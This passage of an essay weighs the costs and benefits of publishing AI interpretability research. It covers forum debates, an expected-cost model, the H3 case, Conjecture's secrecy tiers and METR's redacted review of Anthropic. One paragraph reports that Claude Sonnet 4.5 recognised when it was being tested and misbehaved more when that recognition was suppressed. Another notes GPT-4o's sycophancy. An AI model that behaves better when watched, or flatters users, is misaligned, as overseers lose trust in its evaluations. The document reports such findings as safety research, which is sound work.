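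Publishing might also change how many people work in each field. A commenter who taught at the University of Melbourne said that academics would publish regardless, and preferred that they publish interpretability research. They would probably drift towards work useful for both purposes, but the commenter still thought this better than their existing work.

The boundary between the fields is also unclear. One commenter called Anthropic the biggest publisher of interpretability research and guessed that its interpretability team was under pressure to help the company's capabilities work. Another guessed that the team chose its own research. Sharkey and colleagues later warned that companies publish selectively and often have financial conflicts of interest, so some findings may go unpublished even in a field with many public papers.

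The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn made a different case for openness in a comment on Soares's post, which someone quoted in the discussion under Hobbhahn and Chan's post. 1a3orn thought people underestimated the harm of secrecy because they imagined interpretability as mostly theoretical. If it needed only one big insight, a closed group might find it without losing much. But interpretability also produces software, which improves through use. Cars improved through countless small changes, and so did PyTorch, a free library for building neural networks, as thousands of users complained, corrected the documentation and rewrote parts of the code. If the goal is an excellent interpretability package that every PyTorch user runs, a closed group loses most of the people who would improve it. 1a3orn accepted that such tools would probably increase capabilities too, and would have accepted a six-month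 acceleration in exchange for them.

The commenter who quoted 1a3orn also expected these tools to steer developers towards more understandable models. But as another comment pointed out, someone could combine understandable parts into an AGI that nobody understood.

By January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues still found few interpretability tools that people used to make leading systems safer, so a large public literature had not yet produced the package that 1a3orn had in mind. This does not show that a closed group would have done better, and a field with few finished tools may need more users to test them.

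James Payor, another commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, objected to seeking a wide audience at all. He thought that whole classes of mechanistic interpretability research, if successful, would make architectures easier to improve. He called winning prestige from capabilities researchers "drinking from a poisoned well", because they would give the most credit to the work that helped them most. Someone replied that Anthropic's papers on transformer circuits, including the work on induction heads, could attract many researchers to interpretability and lead to excellent work on alignment. Payor answered that the papers also attracted people who wanted better architectures, and cited Hyena, a design partly inspired by that work. He admired the papers and was glad to have read them, but thought that publishing them had probably been quite harmful.

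Neither side counted how many people the papers had drawn into each kind of work. Payor's stronger point was that capabilities research offers more money and attention and seems to make progress more easily, so a newcomer who finds transformers fascinating may well end up there. He preferred to recruit through invitation-only workshops and to share findings within a "local cluster" of trusted people. When another commenter asked how such a cluster would work across organisations, Payor said he mostly meant keeping research within one group, because he had no better idea.

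## Weighing lost progress against leaked capabilities

Hobbhahn and Chan left each researcher to weigh a small but likely benefit against a large but unlikely harm. A simple calculation shows how people who agree about almost everything else can still reach opposite decisions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a result saves safety researchers one month of work. It also gives capabilities researchers a little help, which usually brings powerful AI 0.2 months closer. But with probability p, the result holds a major insight, and publishing it brings powerful AI 24 months closer. The expected cost, in months, is

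0.2(1 − p) + 24p

If p is 2%, the loss from publishing is about 0.68 months, and publishing is worth it. If p is 5%, the loss is about 1.39 months, and the researcher should keep the result private. The break-even point is about 3.4%, which lies between 1% and 10%, two probabilities that Kwa found hard to tell apart in such matters.

Even at a probability of 2%, the rare case of major harm makes up about 70% of the total expected harm. Experience is a poor guide to such a risk, because someone who published twenty results, each at the break-even risk, would have about an even chance of never seeing a major harm.

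The model's main assumption is that a month gained and a month lost count equally. That is reasonable if all that matters is whether safety research finishes before powerful AI arrives. But governments also need time to write laws, and a paper on neural networks does not speed that up. If a lost month counts double, the break-even point falls to about 1.3%. The model also assumes that nobody else would have found the major insight in those 24 months. If a rival would have found it after one year, publishing loses only 12 months, and the break-even point rises to about 6.8%.

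Few people in the 2023 debate offered numbers. One commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* guessed that publishing norms could change the speed of capabilities research by around 10%, which could raise or lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1% to 1%, depending on how likely one thinks an AI catastrophe is. The commenter also thought it reasonable to believe that such norms hardly matter. The other person in the exchange agreed that norms could substantially affect capabilities, but expected them to substantially affect interpretability too, and thought the proposed caution would do more harm than good.

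These estimates concern the habits of a whole field, so they are little help in estimating p for a single paper. They do suggest that the two sides had similar downsides in mind, since the six-month acceleration that 1a3orn would have accepted over five years is also a speed-up of 10%.

The two people in that exchange nearly made a bet that would have produced some evidence. The cautious one pointed out that university courses often assign the work of Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, and took this as a sign that reading it makes people better at building AI. The other thought lecturers chose it because it was interesting and well presented. They discussed betting on a survey that would ask good engineers for the ten most useful things to read, but wanted different odds.

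### What became of H3

The best-documented case of leaked capabilities began with Anthropic's study of induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue repeated sequences. In December 2022, "Hungry Hungry Hippos" used that study to design H3, an alternative to the transformer.

A transformer relies on attention, which compares every word in a text with every other word. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, so a text ten times as long needs a hundred times as many. H3 replaces most of the attention with state space models, which read a text in order and keep a running summary of it. The computation they need grows only slightly faster than the text, so going from 1,000 words to 10,000 multiplies it by about 13.

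Earlier state space models had been worse than transformers at language. To find out why, H3's designers tested them on small artificial tasks based on what induction heads do, such as recalling which symbol had followed another earlier in a sequence. The models did badly, so the designers added parts that let a model remember recent symbols and compare them with earlier ones, and the new design could do the tasks. The designers had learned from Anthropic's finding about induction heads that a good language model needs to be able to do this.

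Readers on LessWrong disagreed about how much this mattered. One called H3 the first real example of a danger that had seemed theoretical. Chan, who recalled that worries about H3 had helped prompt his post with Hobbhahn, thought H3 should not change anyone's mind much. Other researchers had credited interpretability with earlier advances, and as far as he knew none had reached the best models. He cited the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat designs that rely on human insight. But he did not conclude that everything was safe to publish, since a single lasting advance could have a very large effect.

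H3 has had more lasting influence than Chan's comment suggested. Mamba, released in December 2023, took part of its basic structure from H3, and its designers again tested it on an induction-head task. By 2025, IBM and Nvidia were releasing language models that combined Mamba layers with attention. These were not the most capable models of their day, and the companies that build those rarely describe their architectures, so outsiders cannot tell how widely the idea is used. No one can say how much later it would have come without Anthropic's paper. The leak was real, but nothing public suggests that it brought powerful AI anywhere near 24 months closer.

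Potts regards such cases as successes for interpretability and thinks there are many more. He argues that all major innovations in AI derive from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. His main example is attention. Researchers who studied it found "attention sinks", positions in a text that absorb much of a model's attention regardless of what the words there mean, and he credits this kind of study with numerous fundamental improvements. In response to the bitter lesson, he cites positional encodings, the signals that mark each word's position in a transformer's input. Careful study of what transformers had learned led to better encodings, which helped make today's very long inputs possible.

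However, much of that work came from people who were trying to improve models, so it does not show that safety researchers leaked capabilities. The induction heads study remains the stronger example of such a leak.

### What safety gained

The worked example assumes that publishing saves safety researchers a month. If a result would save them less than 0.2 months, it would not be worth publishing in this example even if p were zero.

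In the H3 discussion, one commenter agreed that interpretability research had rarely led to lasting capability gains, but said it had done just as little for alignment. The commenter could credit it with only one new alignment method, activation addition, which steers a model by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity. A reply named a second, similar method. The first commenter expected capabilities researchers to benefit more than alignment researchers from any general finding, because their problem is easier and more people work on it. The commenter therefore wanted interpretability researchers to study narrow questions about models' values.

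Another commenter objected that capabilities research may be easier because there are many ways to make a model stronger, in which case one more adds little. If there are hardly any ways to align a model, a single workable one could be worth a great deal. The commenter also warned that narrow projects only solve the problems they aim at, while broad ones may turn up problems that nobody knew about. This is a good reason not to judge a finding by how many people could use it, though neither commenter had data on how much each side had gained.

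Two years later, Potts still could not point to a safety success. When OpenAI's model GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its answers. OpenAI traced the causes through informal analysis and fixed the problem by changing the model's later training and its standing instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody found a circuit responsible for the behavior. Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely for now on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would still invest seriously in interpretability, because he expected those tests to start failing as the stakes rose.

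The following month, Anthropic reported the kind of use he had been missing. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, its researchers found internal activity linked to the model recognising that it was being tested. When they suppressed this activity, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so the ordinary tests had made it look somewhat better behaved than it was. The finding contributed only modestly to one audit, but the researchers could not easily have made it by watching the model's answers.

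The benefits and leaks recorded so far have been small. They provide little evidence about what will happen if interpretability succeeds, which is the case both Soares and Nanda wanted people to plan for.

### Conjecture's three levels

The model assumes that a result is either published to everyone or not shared at all. If a researcher could share a result with most of the people who would use it for safety, and with nobody who would use it for capabilities, the tradeoff would largely disappear. Conjecture, an alignment start-up led by Connor Leahy, published its internal rules for trying to do this.

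The company classes each project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project. Private projects may be shared with certain groups, such as the staff of another alignment organisation, and public ones with anyone. Leahy, the "infohazard coordinator", has access to everything and assigns each project's level with its leader. Anyone may ask to make a new project secret, and Leahy must justify a refusal. Projects that could conceivably advance capabilities start as secret.

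Releasing information is much harder than hiding it. A secret project becomes private only if every member and the coordinator agree. It then becomes public only if every member agrees again and a strong majority of trusted outsiders also agree. Yudkowsky, Christiano and two other researchers were under consideration as the trusted outsiders. Requiring unanimity keeps a careless member from publishing something dangerous alone, but it also means that any member who is too nervous can block a harmless release. If each of five members would approve a safe release 90% of the time, and they decide independently, all five will approve only 59% of the time.

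Conjecture justified the strictness with a calculation. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that thirty people all do so is 21%. At 99% each it is 74%, and at 90% only 4%. The calculation assumes that people leak independently, but it shows why the company did not want to tell everyone everything. On the same assumption, the large closed community that Soares imagined would have about a 5% chance of keeping a secret if it had three hundred members who were each 99% reliable.

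Staff sign confidentiality agreements, and anyone who leaks on purpose, including a senior leader, loses their job immediately. The coordinator judges whether a leak was deliberate, but if Leahy is the suspect, the next person in a fixed order of succession decides. Honest mistakes are mostly forgiven so that people will report them quickly. Between organisations, enforcement depends mainly on reputation, which Conjecture thought was enough while the field was small.

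The policy avoids one of the problems Taylor described at MIRI, because employees may generally say that they are working on something secret. The company openly acknowledged other drawbacks. It wrote that almost all ideas are useful only as input to other people's thinking, and that asking many people about one's work "helps a lot". Yet in one of its examples, an employee at a social event meets someone with an exciting idea related to a secret project. The employee may listen but not discuss the idea, even though they might never get another chance to talk to that person. Under the policy, staff on secret projects should also avoid writing things down where possible, which makes leaks less likely but mistakes harder to catch.

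The company also expected secrecy to be emotionally hard on employees, because most were young, many had moved from abroad, and they socialized mostly with colleagues. It considered making sure no one had only secret work, and letting a trusted friend know the outline of a project. These measures were partly for security, since a lonely employee is more likely to reveal secrets.

Conjecture published the rules while it was still trying them out, and the document doesn't record how many projects it later released or how many secrets leaked. It shows that a company can manage limited sharing in an orderly way, but not that the sharing was wide enough to replace publication.

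Independent researchers have no coordinator to ask, and Payor admitted that his trusted groups were not a good solution for them or for small organisations. One commenter imagined a website where authors choose their readers, a way for independents to find groups they trust, and legal agreements not to use the work for capabilities without permission, but could not picture it working. Another, who was about to publish an interpretability paper, could not tell whether it was risky and offered to send it to the private circle first if someone would supply the link. People outside the circle may need its advice most because they have the fewest colleagues to ask.

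Another form of limited sharing is to publish research for people but filter it out of what AI models read. This could address Hobbhahn and Chan's worry that future AI systems might read about how researchers test them. However, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* predicted that no such filter would be completely reliable. Filtering also depends on every developer's cooperation, and it does not stop a human reader from using a result to build a stronger model.

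### Who checks what a company withholds

By 2026, AI companies, rather than small nonprofits, held the largest body of withheld research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, used internal company data to measure how much AI was speeding up AI research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI assistance probably accounted for most of the gain.

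Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, calling it "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to say that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

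The hidden evidence was about the pace of AI progress, not alignment, so the case does not show that Anthropic is holding back safety research. But it is a good test of whether a trusted insider can substitute for open scrutiny, as Larks had suggested for MIRI's donors.

The arrangement has produced at least one useful disagreement. Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026 and showed METR a private version. In its published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but it was more concerned than Anthropic and thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

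Ajeya Cotra of METR had argued in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), that verdicts of this kind are not enough. She wanted evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. She also described how secrecy directly hinders safety work. Researchers at AI companies read one another's public reports to learn how rivals train and monitor their models, but the reports usually lack the detail they need. Sharing that detail privately between competitors is socially and legally awkward, and she wrote that an attempt at a private programme had proved very difficult. This weakens the hope that private sharing among companies could replace publication. Cotra accepted that evaluators would have to leave out some intellectual property, but a report that omits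 most of its best evidence falls well short of her standard.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, then requested the full report in late November. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White, refused on 4 December. White (2026) said in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the withheld information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could also accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

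An AI company can have a safety reason to keep its methods from rivals, because it fears a race, and a commercial reason, because it wants to win that race. Both reasons can be sincere, and an outsider who sees only the redaction cannot tell which one led to it. The company's choices would reveal more when the two reasons conflict, for example when a finding would make rivals' models safer without making them stronger.

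Byrne (2026) replied the same day, saying the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. He accepted that companies could have reason to keep commercial secrets out of print, but not to withhold them from a committee that could read them in confidence, and he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic's rivals would gain little from that copy unless someone leaked it, so the danger of speeding them up would be a weaker justification for a second refusal.
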